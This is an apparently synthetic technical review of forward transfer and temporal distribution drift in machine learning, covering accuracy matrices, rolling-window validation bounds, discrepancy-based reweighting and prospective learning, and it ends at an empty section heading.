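# Forward transfer as a training objective when data change over time

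## What forward transfer means when data change over time

In machine learning, forward transfer is how well a model trained on data up to some date performs on later data, sometimes expressed as a gain over a reference model. People usually choose models by their scores on in-period held-out data, which comes from the same period as the training data but isn't used for training. When the process that produces the data keeps changing, a model can do well on this held-out data and badly on later data. An alternative is to train and select models for their performance on future data, usually by using labelled data from just after the training period as a stand-in.

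Suppose a company must choose between two classifiers, A and B, trained on the same three years of records. The usual validation method is to shuffle the records, set aside a tenth, train on the rest, and compare the models on the tenth. On this in-period held-out data, A is right 85% of the time and B 80%, so the company would choose A. A year later, A is right 62% of the time and B 68%. Because of the shuffle, the held-out records have the same mix of dates as the training records. The validation scores are therefore fair estimates of accuracy on other records from those three years, but they don't measure accuracy on records from the following year. A larger held-out set would only make the estimates more precise.

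Ordinary training has the same limitation. Most models come from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write as the search for the model f that minimises

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n training examples and the loss ℓ penalises wrong predictions. Every example has equal weight, whether it dates from last week or from nine years ago. If the data always come from one fixed distribution, this average is a good estimate of the loss on future data. If the distribution moves, it is a poor one, as Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, point out. They make forward transfer the explicit objective instead: given data up to time T, find the model that best predicts the data up to some later time T + K. (Their method does this by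 learning how much weight each training example should have.)

Reversals like the one between A and B occur in real data, though they can be small. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using reviews from 2014 to 2023 and a new training cutoff every half-year. They measured squared error, giving each of the five ratings equal weight. A small recurrent network, which reads a review token by token, had an in-period error of 0.680, against 0.686 for a small Transformer. On later reviews the Transformer did better, with an error of 0.776 against 0.797. The in-period difference could be noise, since there were only three random seeds per model and no significance tests. The later gap was larger between two convolutional networks of different sizes trained only on the first half of 2014. Both had an in-period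 error of 0.782, so in-period validation could not have shown which to choose, but their errors on later reviews were 0.935 and 1.078.

Users need a model with a high future score, which may not be the model whose score falls least. Holzinger and Colletti also trained classifiers to tell male from female portraits in American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. Their largest convolutional network lost 13.7 points between its own period and later years, close to the worst decline of all 21 models, but still had the highest later accuracy, 79.0%. The steadiest model, a small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure, lost only 7.1 points but ended at 62.3%. Choosing a model by in-period validation would have worked well here.

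### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the distribution that produces the data. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is the distribution of labels, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given an input. For a classifier that assigns research preprints to subjects based on their titles, X is the title and Y is the subject.

- **Covariate drift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. Titles fill up with the names of new methods, but any given title still belongs to the subject it belonged to before.
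- **Label drift** is a change in P(Y). Machine learning grows from a small share of all preprints to a large one.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input calls for a different label. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of five datasets that each span years, give an example: "neural network attack" was at first a popular phrase in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning.

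Real data usually combine covariate drift and concept drift, but the two cause errors in different ways. Covariate drift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y | X) correctly for every possible title. Real models get worse because the new titles fall where they had few examples to learn from. Under concept drift, even a perfect model of the past gives wrong answers later, and a shuffled held-out set doesn't reveal the problem because it mixes old and new labels. Yao and colleagues measured an average performance drop of 20% from in-period to later data across their datasets.

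### The accuracy matrix and the 2017 formula

An accuracy matrix records the score for every combination of training cutoff and test period. Its entry R(i, j) is the score on period j of the model trained up to period i. An invented one for three periods, in per cent:

| | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained up to period 1 | 88 | 70 | 58 |
| Trained up to period 2 | 84 | 87 | 66 |
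| Trained up to period 3 | 80 | 83 | 86 |

The diagonal holds scores on held-out data from the last period of training. Scores on later periods are to the right of the diagonal, and scores on earlier periods are to the left.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built this matrix for continual learning, in which one model is updated repeatedly as new data arrive, without starting again from scratch. With T periods, they defined forward transfer as

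FWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(j−1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2, …, T.

Each term is the accuracy on period j of the model trained on everything before j, minus a baseline b(j), the accuracy of the same network at random initialisation. For two equally common classes, the baseline is about 50%. In the invented matrix, R(1, 2) = 70 and R(2, 3) = 66, so forward transfer is ((70 − 50) + (66 − 50)) / 2 = 18 points.

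Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran their experiments on separate tasks rather than successive time periods. In one series, each of twenty tasks introduced new image classes. A model cannot recognise classes it was not trained on, so they expected little forward transfer in this setting and concentrated on forgetting. When data drift, the set of labels often stays the same from one period to the next. R(j−1, j) is then typically well above chance, and it is the score that a deployed model obtains.

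The baseline looks important but makes no difference to a choice between models, provided that it is the same for all of them. Subtract the forward transfer of B from that of A and b(j) cancels in every term:

FWT(A) − FWT(B) = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R_A(j−1, j) − R_B(j−1, j)].

The opening example has a single date and a baseline of 50. A scores 62 and B scores 68, so their forward transfers are 12 and 18. Subtracting the same baseline from both scores leaves the six-point difference unchanged, so maximising forward transfer also maximises performance on the next period.

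The proviso does not always hold. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) compares three pretrained models and uses the pretrained model's score before further training as the baseline. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) allows the baseline to be any "untrained or reference model". Suppose one language model starts at 60 and reaches 70 on the next period, while another starts at 50 and reaches 65. The second model has the larger forward transfer, 15 against 10. This shows how much the training contributed, but a user who wants correct answers should still choose the model that reaches 70.

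Comparisons between dates are harder because later data may be easier or more difficult. The largest convolutional network in the yearbook experiments, trained through 1978, scored 85.9% on held-out portraits from that year and 91.4% on average in the years after it, most likely because the later portraits were easier to classify. A baseline of 50% at every date doesn't correct for this. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, therefore divide the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t by the accuracy of a model trained at τ, A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ), and cap the ratio at 1. If both accuracies fall together, the data have become harder, but if only the numerator falls, the old model has become outdated.

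This ratio is useful for diagnosis but risky for choosing between models, because its denominator also depends on the training method. A method that scores 60 on new data both with and without retraining has a perfect ratio of 1. Another that scores 68 without retraining and 85 with it has a ratio of only 0.8, although it is the better choice. To choose between models, one should compare their scores on the same later dates.

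### A competing use of the term

Many researchers instead use "forward transfer" to mean how much earlier training helps a model learn a new task, measured after the model has seen that task's data. They replace R(j−1, j) with R(j, j), and the baseline with s(j), the score of a separate model trained on task j alone. Forward transfer is then the average of R(j, j) − s(j). *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) is an early example of this usage.

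Suppose that, in the invented matrix, separate models trained on period 2 alone and on period 3 alone would score 84 and 85. The gain in learning is ((87 − 84) + (86 − 85)) / 2 = 2 points, compared with 18 under the 2017 formula. Someone who deploys a model on next year's data has no labels from that year to train on, so they can't yet benefit from the 2-point gain.

Papers from 2026 define forward transfer differently even within research on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) measures it before the robot trains on the task in question. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures it afterwards, against a model trained on that task alone. When Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained a model on five one-armed tasks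 in turn, with no safeguard against forgetting, forward transfer was +11.6 on a 100-point scale. But the model's average score over the five tasks was only 31.4 at the end, because it had lost most of what it learned earlier. A model can therefore have high forward transfer in this sense and still be nearly useless outside its latest task.

In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also study whether earlier tasks help a model learn a new one, and they state that this is not what the 2017 metric measures. Their question is sensible when labels are scarce. In their most favourable pairing of tasks, adding well-chosen data from the earlier task to ten labelled examples of the new one raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to roughly the level that twenty examples of the new task alone would give.

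The choice of definition can change the sign of forward transfer and the ranking of methods. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports results under both definitions for a language model trained on six tasks in sequence. One variant of the training method scored −0.64 when tested before learning each task and +1.61 when tested after. Among the five variants compared, the full method ranked last on the test before learning and second on the test after it.

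Other papers define forward transfer differently. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malicious code analysis, averages every entry to the right of the diagonal and subtracts nothing, which for the invented matrix gives (70 + 58 + 66) / 3, or about 64.7. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) measures speed. It divides the number of passes through the data a model needs to reach 90% accuracy the first time by the number it needs on a later, related task. A value of 1 means no transfer. Readers therefore can't interpret a forward transfer figure without knowing whether the model had already trained on the test period and what, if anything, the researchers subtracted.

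### Horizon, average and worst case

The 2017 formula looks one period ahead, and a deployed model may have to last longer. The horizon is how far past the end of the available data it must perform. For a horizon of K periods, Yao and colleagues use two scores, neither with a baseline:

Average = mean over t of [R(t, t+1) + … + R(t, t+K)] / K

Worst case = mean over t of the lowest among R(t, t+1), …, R(t, t+K)

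In the invented matrix, only the model trained up to period 1 has two later periods to be tested on. Over a horizon of two periods, its average is (70 + 58) / 2 = 64 and its worst case is 58.

The right horizon follows from how often the model will be retrained. A team that replaces its model every six months needs each version to last six months, plus whatever time passes between the last training example and the first day of use. The choice between A and B shows how much depends on this. Assume that both decline in a straight line over the year, A from 85 to 62 and B from 80 to 68, that the company uses its model evenly, and that each new version starts again from the same level. The results for two schedules are:

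| Retraining | Average, A | Average, B | Worst case, A | Worst case, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 79.25 | 77 | 73.5 | 74 |
| Every 12 months | 73.5 | 74 | 62 | 68 |

With yearly retraining, B is better both on average and at the worst moment. With retraining every six months, A is better on average, but B is half a point better at the worst moment. With retraining every three months, A would be better on both scores, and the ordinary validation would have led to the right choice. Which score to prefer depends on how much harm errors do. A shop that recommends products can tolerate a poor month if the year is good, but a hospital that predicts which patients will deteriorate may not be able to.

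The period over which a benchmark scores a model need not match how long a team would use that model before replacing it. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) use the same average and worst-case scores over 12 months for news text, three years for news headlines, six years for satellite images and for paper titles, and ten years for yearbook portraits. They updated their news models every month and scored each version on each of the following 12 months. A team that deployed a new version every month would care mostly about the first month's score.

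Another measure is how long a model can run before it needs replacing. Iovine and colleagues define a stability horizon as the longest time gap at which a model keeps a chosen fraction of the accuracy of a freshly trained one. On satellite images of land use, a model updated by simple fine-tuning had an average stability horizon of 5.1 years with the fraction set at 0.6. This threshold is generous, since it allows a model to lose 40% of the attainable accuracy. A higher fraction, such as the 0.9 they give as an example, can only shorten the horizon or leave it unchanged.

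### Why the aim differs from avoiding forgetting

Research on continual learning has mostly tried instead to keep a model from losing what it learned earlier. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure this by backward transfer, the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over all periods i before the last. In the invented matrix it is ((80 − 88) + (83 − 87)) / 2 = −6, so the final model has lost an average of six points on the earlier periods. Suppose another way of training raised R(2, 3) from 66 to 70 and lowered R(3, 1) from 80 to 60. Forward transfer would rise from 18 to 20 and backward transfer fall from −6 to −16. This would be an improvement for a user who will never see data like period 1 again.

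Such a user is making an assumption about the future, and so is everyone who trains for retention. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue that minimising the average loss over all tasks seen so far assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. This can be reasonable when, for example, a learner gradually explores a large but stable world. When the world changes irreversibly, the old data bias the model towards answers that are no longer correct. If this bias is permanent and a new task lasts longer than a critical duration, which they derive, the harm from the old knowledge outweighs its initial benefit. They propose minimising expected future error under an explicit model of future tasks, which includes full retention as a special case. They limit their claim to performance and accept that remembering may be valuable in itself.

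*Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023), however, compares continual learning methods and finds that models which forget less also transfer better to the next task. Most of the rank correlations between retention and transfer are above 0.5. The paper measures few-shot transfer, in which the model receives a handful of labelled examples of the new task before the test. The result supports retention where old knowledge makes new learning easier. It is weaker evidence about a model that must predict next year's data with no labels from that year, especially under concept drift, where some of what the model retained has become false.

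## How much past data to use when the distribution drifts

Anyone who trains or tests a model on drifting data must decide how far back to go. The latest data alone may be so few that chance strongly affects the result. A sample covering many years is larger, but much of it describes conditions that no longer hold. Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. Helmbold and Long (1994) considered a fixed distribution of inputs whose correct labels gradually change. Bartlett (1992) let inputs and labels drift together, and assumed only that the distribution moves by at most a fixed amount, Δ, from one period to the next.

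### The best window under bounded drift

The simplest version of the problem is to estimate one number, such as the current error rate of a finished model. Suppose that one labelled example arrives in each period and that the true error rate changes by at most Δ per period. The natural estimate is the model's average error over the last k periods, which can be wrong for two reasons. The oldest example in the window is k − 1 periods old, so the error rate at that time was within (k − 1)Δ of today's, and the average over the window can't be further off than that. Chance adds an error of order 1/√k, because averaging k independent examples reduces random variation by a factor of √k. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give the resulting bound, which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

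(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k.

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero, Δ − 1/(2k^(3/2)) = 0, gives k = (2Δ)^(−2/3). The best window is therefore of order Δ^(−2/3), and substituting it back gives an error of order Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001, which would let the error rate move by up to 36.5 percentage points in a year if each period were a day, the bound works out as follows:

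| Window k | Outdated data, (k − 1)Δ | Chance, 1/√k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| 63 | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| 126 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.214 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 1.031 |

The error is smallest, at about 0.19, when k is near 63. Halving or doubling the window raises the bound by less than 0.03, so a rough choice is good enough. The error would keep falling towards zero as data accumulated if there were no drift, but drift stops it at a level that depends on Δ. Slower drift lowers that level only gradually. If Δ were eight times smaller, the best window would be four times as long and the error would halve.

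Training a model requires more data than testing one, because the learner must estimate the losses of many candidate models at once. For binary classifiers, theorists measure the size of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises the classical result, in which the chance term becomes √(d/k), the best window is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3). A class with eight times the VC dimension needs a window twice as long and still has twice the error. Long proved in the 1990s that a learner can reach this rate, and Barve and Long proved that no method can improve on it in the worst case. Better bounds are possible for some kinds of drift, and Freund and Mansour obtained them for drift at a constant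 rate.

*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies classifiers that split the input space with a flat boundary and learn from labels that are partly incorrect. It again uses windows of order Δ^(−2/3) and obtains an error term proportional to Δ^(1/3), this time for an algorithm with a practical running time.

### Adding a horizon

The bound above concerns today's error rate, but a deployed model has to work later. The extension to a horizon of h periods is an original calculation, not a result from these papers, though it needs only the same assumption once more. If the error rate moves by at most Δ per period, it moves by at most hΔ over h periods. The error in predicting the later rate is then at most

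(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k + hΔ.

The new term doesn't contain k, so it doesn't affect the derivative. With Δ = 0.001, the best window is about 63 periods whether the model must work tomorrow or 100 periods from now, but the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.29. Beyond a horizon of about 188 periods, the new term adds more to the bound than outdated data and chance combined.

The same is true of training. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) treats the case h = 1. It assumes that the loss of every model in the class moves by at most Δ per period and that the model is trained on the last m examples. Its bound on the extra loss in the next period, relative to the best model in the class, contains the term (m + 1)Δ. Repeating the argument for a general horizon gives (m − 1 + 2h)Δ. The horizon counts twice because the trained model may get worse while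 the best alternative gets better. The 2hΔ part is again the same for every window.

Knowing the direction of the drift makes a better estimate possible. If the error rate rises by exactly Δ every period, the average over the window lags behind the future rate by hΔ + (k − 1)Δ/2, and adding this amount to the estimate removes the lag. Predictors that take time as an input are meant to learn such a trend from the data. If the direction is unknown, an upward correction is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, and no choice of window removes the error due to the horizon.

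The error from drift can be much smaller than the bound. If each step is up or down at random, with equal probability, the typical movement after 100 periods is √100 × 0.001 = 0.01 instead of 0.1. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) also treats drift as random once a modeller has accounted for the predictable part. It derives formulas for giving past data less weight and tunes them by cross-validation.

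### Old data that still resemble the target

Training only on a recent window assumes that newer data are more relevant. This can waste good data, since a shop's sales from last December may be a better guide to this December than its sales from June. *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) makes this objection to the assumption of bounded drift, which justifies training on recent examples but offers no way to benefit from older ones.

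To use old data selectively, one needs a measure of how much they differ from the target. Early theory used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible examples and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. It counts every change, even one that makes no difference to any model under consideration. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use the discrepancy instead. For two distributions D and D′ and a class of models H, it is

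disc(D, D′) = sup over f in H of |loss of f on D − loss of f on D′|,

or, roughly, the largest change in loss that any model in the class would suffer. They illustrate the difference with inputs that have two coordinates and models that use only the first. If the second coordinate shifts far enough, the old and new inputs barely overlap and the L1 distance approaches 2. But if the first coordinate has the same distribution as before and alone determines the label, every model has the same loss as before, and the discrepancy is 0. The old data are then as useful as new ones.

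One can't calculate the discrepancy from a future distribution without labelled examples from it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also define a version that needs only inputs, based on how often pairs of models disagree. This version suits covariate drift, but it stays at zero under pure concept drift because the input distribution doesn't change.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a moderate number of labelled examples from the target period, such as the first few days of a month, and many more from earlier periods. They give each example i a weight qᵢ. When the weights add up to 1, their bound on the target loss combines the weighted training loss, the weighted average discrepancy between past periods and the target, a measure of the model class's complexity, and a chance term proportional to √(Σqᵢ²). They interpret 1/Σqᵢ² as the effective sample size, which is n for n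 equally weighted examples.

Suppose a learner has 100 target examples and 10,000 older ones, and gives each group half of the total weight. The effective sample size is about 396, so the chance term in the bound falls from 1/√100 = 0.10 to about 0.05, ignoring constants. If the older data have a discrepancy of 0.02 from the target, half of that, 0.01, is added to the bound, so using them is clearly worthwhile. At a discrepancy of 0.1, the added 0.05 cancels the reduction in the chance term.

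Their algorithm chooses the weights and the model together, alternating between the two. To test a simplified version, called SDRIFT, they created three segments of 120 examples each. The third segment was the target. The first had the same distribution as the target, and the second had some labels with the wrong sign. Even with every label in the second segment reversed, SDRIFT had a lower error than training on the target examples alone, because it could use the first segment and give the second little weight. A window that extends back from the present can't include the first segment without the second. The test was generous to SDRIFT, though, because Awasthi and colleagues tuned three settings on a separate validation set of 1,200 examples, ten times the size of a segment. Few users with that many labels would leave them out of training.

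Compared with training on the target segment alone, SDRIFT reduced squared error by 3% to 6% on four real regression tasks and by 60% on a fifth, a dataset of gas measurements. Weights that simply decay with age reduced the error on the gas data by only 6%. SDRIFT improved accuracy by 1% to 13% on four classification tasks, but a time-series method did better on one of them, room occupancy. In all these experiments, the test examples came from the target segment, for which the learner already had some labels.

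### Letting the data choose the window

In practice nobody knows Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal showed that a learner doesn't need to know it, resolving an open problem that Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the window. Before each doubling, it compares each model's average loss over the last r examples with its average loss over the last 2r. If the largest difference across all models in the class is small enough to be due to chance, the window grows. Otherwise the algorithm stops and keeps r examples. The guarantee matches, up to a constant factor, what the same kind of bound would give a learner that fully knew the drift. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) extends the idea to estimating the probabilities of categories when their number is unknown or infinite.

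Han and colleagues apply the idea to validation. They start from models that someone has already trained, and use an adaptive rolling window to estimate each model's current loss. For every window k, they first calculate the average loss μ̂(k) over the n validation examples in it. They then calculate a margin for chance from the observed standard deviation v̂ of those losses:

ψ̂(k) = v̂ √(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 8M log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

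where M is the width of the range of possible losses and δ is a small probability of failure. The bias from outdated data is harder to estimate, because the true current loss is unknown. Han and colleagues compare each window with every shorter window i:

φ̂(k) = max over i ≤ k of [|μ̂(k) − μ̂(i)| − ψ̂(k) − ψ̂(i)], or 0 if this is negative.

Chance alone could make two averages differ by as much as the sum of their margins, so only a difference beyond that counts as evidence of drift. The method selects the window with the smallest φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k). Here is an invented example with three candidate windows:

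| Window | Average error | Margin ψ̂ | Estimated bias φ̂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 months | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 16 months | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The averages for one and four months differ by 0.01, well within their margins. The averages for four and 16 months differ by 0.09, more than their combined margin of 0.06. The method therefore uses four months of data and estimates the error rate at 0.29. Using all 16 months would have given 0.20.

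Han and colleagues prove an oracle inequality for this choice, which compares the method with what someone who knew the true drift could achieve. With high probability, the error of the estimate is at most a logarithmic factor times the smallest achievable sum of true bias and chance error. If the distribution has been constant for the last K periods but was different before then, the method does about as well as if K were given. If the drift is at most Δ per period, the error is of order Δ^(1/3), and the method doesn't need Δ as an input.

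### From one model to many

To choose between two models, Han and colleagues calculate the difference between the models' losses on each validation example and apply the adaptive window to those differences, rather than estimating each model's loss separately. If an unusual year raises both error rates by ten points, each error rate has drifted but the difference has not, so the comparison can use a longer window. When the models are similar, the differences also vary less from example to example than the losses do, which further reduces the chance error.

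With more than two candidates, a single-elimination tournament compares them in pairs, and the winner of each comparison advances. Choosing among m models takes m − 1 comparisons, each of which may use a different window. The tournament's guarantee resembles the one for a single comparison, with additional logarithmic factors, but it requires stronger assumptions. It covers regression with bounded predictions and responses, and the distribution of inputs must stay fixed, which rules out covariate drift.

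Han and colleagues compared the tournament with validation on fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. In simulations, the candidates were estimates of a changing mean, each from a different length of training data, with only two to four validation examples per period. One real task was to estimate, week by week, the share of machine-learning preprints that concern deep learning, using five validation papers a week for 200 weeks. The other was to predict the prices of 211,432 apartments sold in Dubai between 2008 and 2023. Each month had ten candidate models, two learning algorithms with five training windows each. The table gives squared errors (for the simulations and the topic share, relative to the true or measured value; for prices, on a logarithmic scale), so lower is better:

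| Task | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, low noise | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Changing mean, low noise | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Changing mean, high noise | 2.052 | 4.425 | 2.934 | 1.920 | 1.771 | 1.784 |
| Topic share (× 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartment prices | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

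The adaptive method beat every fixed window in only one row, where the mean changed a lot and the noise was low, but it was never far behind the best window, which differed greatly between tasks. A window of 64 weeks was best for the topic share, while 64 months was among the worst for apartment prices. A fixed window of 16 periods did exactly as well as the adaptive method on both real datasets, and the evidence against it comes from the simulation with large changes and low noise. Han and colleagues set M to zero in their experiments, which drops part of the safety margin that the theory requires.

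### Newer methods

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelet denoising, a technique from signal processing. The method treats the past losses as a noisy signal and rewrites it as a sum of components that describe changes at different times and scales. Small components are probably noise, so the method shrinks all components towards zero, removes the smallest entirely, and reconstructs the signal. The last value is the estimate of the current loss. With the simplest wavelets, which are step-shaped, the guarantee is similar to that of Mazzetto and Upfal. Smoother wavelets can also follow a curved trend, whereas a window must average over the curve or become very short.

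In simulations with a smoothly oscillating signal, low noise and an unknown noise level, the smoother wavelets had a mean squared error of 0.020, against 0.384 for the adaptive rolling window. On a signal that jumped at random between two values, the errors were much closer, at 0.188 and 0.203. Baby and colleagues also repeated the Dubai experiment with less validation data. With 1% of the sales for validation and 79% for training, step-shaped wavelets had an error of 0.0722 and the rolling window 0.0790. With 5% for validation and 75% for training, the wavelets had an error of 0.0736 and the rolling window 0.0719. The two methods' best results were almost the same, but the wavelets achieved theirs with a fifth as many validation examples.

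*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) keeps the window but chooses its length with a simpler rule, following earlier work by Huang and Wang. The rule compares every candidate window with all shorter ones and picks the longest that shows no significant shift. Because longer windows give more stable estimates, it shortens the window only when there is evidence that the older data do harm.

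### Why the best model today may not be the best later

The adaptive rolling window and the wavelet method both estimate loss at the latest time step. In the Dubai experiments, the researchers chose each month's model using validation sales from that month and earlier, then tested it on other sales from the same month, so the forecast horizon was zero. Han and colleagues say they measure performance on the current distribution and leave trends and seasonality to future work. Their method is an improvement over using a shuffled held-out set, but the model that performs best on the latest data may still do worse than others on later data.

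A choice between models depends on how quickly the gap between them can change. Suppose one model leads by g points, with a measurement error of at most e points, and the true gap moves by at most c points per period. By the same reasoning as for the horizon bound, the lead is certain to last only (g − e)/c periods. The gap between classifiers A and B moves by 11 points over the year, or about 0.92 points a month, so A's initial five-point lead disappears after five and a half months. If the estimate could be wrong by one point, the company could count on A's lead for a little over four months. Current validation data can't reveal this change unless they also show which way the gap is moving.

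## Learning predictors that change with time

Training on a window of past data, however well chosen, yields one predictor that stays the same until the next retraining. If the drift follows a pattern, a learner could instead produce a different predictor for each future date. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of such learners. It builds on a shorter paper with the same main title by the Future Learning Collective (2022), who conjectured that some changing sequences can be learned only in this way and that others are too complex to learn at all.

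### Judging a sequence of predictors

De Silva and colleagues treat the data as a stochastic process, a series of random examples (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂), … whose distribution can change over time and depend on earlier examples. After seeing the data up to time t, the learner outputs a sequence of predictors h = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each time. In practice, the sequence is a single model that takes time as an extra input.

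The prospective loss of h is its average loss over the entire future:

L_t(h) = lim sup, as τ → ∞, of (1/τ) × Σ ℓ(h_s(X_s), Y_s), summed over s = t + 1, …, t + τ.

The lim sup is the ordinary limit if the average settles down, and otherwise the highest level to which the average keeps returning. Since the future is random, the learner can only aim for a low expected loss given the data so far. This is the prospective risk,

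R_t(h) = E[L_t(h) | data up to time t].

The best achievable risk, R*_t, is the lowest prospective risk of any sequence that depends only on data up to time t. Under this definition the model is not retrained after time t, so the horizon is infinite, whereas the 2017 forward transfer formula covers only the next period.

In the simplest example, there is no input except the time. The label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times:

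| Predictor | Error at odd times | Error at even times | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 0 at odd times, 1 at even times | 20% | 20% | 20% |

More data doesn't help a fixed predictor here. In simulations, a learner that alternated between two predictors approached the best achievable risk of 20%. Learners that weren't given the relationship between the two probabilities, or the fact that the distribution changed at every step, also approached this risk but needed more data.

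### Futures that are predictable only for a while

Suppose instead that each label differs from the previous one with probability 0.9. Someone who knows today's label can predict tomorrow's with an error rate of 10%. The lowest possible error rate for a prediction k steps ahead is (1 − 0.8^k)/2, which is 18% after two steps, 34% after five and 45% after ten. Over an infinite future the average is 50%, so every sequence of predictors has the same prospective risk as guessing.

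For such processes, De Silva and colleagues give later losses less weight. They multiply the weight by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step:

(1 − γ) × Σ γ^(s−t−1) ℓ(h_s(X_s), Y_s), summed over all s > t.

With γ = 0.9, the first seven steps have about half of the total weight, and the best achievable risk is 0.357. Putting other values of γ into their formula gives:

| Discount factor γ | Best achievable risk |
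|---|---|
| 0 (next step only) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 |
| No discount | 0.50 |

Choosing γ thus means choosing a horizon. A follow-up paper, *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), made weighting part of the basic definition, allowing any weights that add up to 1 and never increase with time. This suits deployed models better than an infinite average, which no finite period can affect, even one as long as a model's whole working life.

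### The theorem and its assumptions

Prospective ERM is ordinary training applied to sequences of predictors. In its simplest form, the learner attaches a time to every training input and minimises the average loss on past data as usual. De Silva and colleagues prove that its risk converges to the best achievable risk under three assumptions:

- The data come from one of a finite number of possible processes.
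- The learner searches a class of sequences that can grow as data accumulate, and the best sequence in the class comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable risk.
- Past performance becomes a reliable guide to future performance. For all sequences in the class at once, the gap between average past loss and long-run future loss shrinks to zero.

Convergence means that, for any tolerance and any probability of failure, there is a time after which the learner's risk stays within that tolerance of the best achievable risk, except with that probability. The learner can reach the best achievable risk here because it can work out how the distribution changes, whereas under the bounded drift of the previous section the error could not fall below a level that depended on Δ.

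The third assumption is the most demanding, and it concerns only behavior in the limit. If sales follow a yearly cycle for ten years and the cycle then ends, a learner that relies on the cycle may make many errors before it has enough new data to correct itself. The theorem does not bound how long this correction takes.

The result for repeating cycles is more practical because the number of examples required grows at most in proportion to the length of the cycle. If the cycle length T is known, the learner can train a separate predictor for each of the T positions. For example, a company with 12,000 records and a yearly cycle would have about 1,000 records for each month's predictor.

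ERM without time can fail completely. In the proof, there are two possible inputs, and the correct label of each reverses at every step. Any fixed rule that is right about an input at one step is wrong about it at the next, so its error rate is 50%. In a milder case there are three equally common inputs, and only the label of the middle one alternates. A fixed rule can learn the other two, but it gets the middle one wrong at every second step. If the labels contain no noise, its error rate is 1/6, while a predictor that knows the time makes no errors. (De Silva and colleagues give a figure of 1/3, which is the sum of the error rates at odd and even steps, not their average.)

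When drift is less extreme, a predictor that changes with time helps less. Another of their examples has two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, and both curves shift by an amount Δ at every second step. If the curves are centred at −1 and 1 before the shift and have a standard deviation of 1, using separate thresholds for odd and even steps gives an error rate of 15.9%. One fixed threshold gives 26.1% for Δ = 2 but only 16.6% for Δ = 0.5. At that smaller shift, knowing the time lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, and each separate threshold is learned from only half of the data.

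### Experiments with switching tasks

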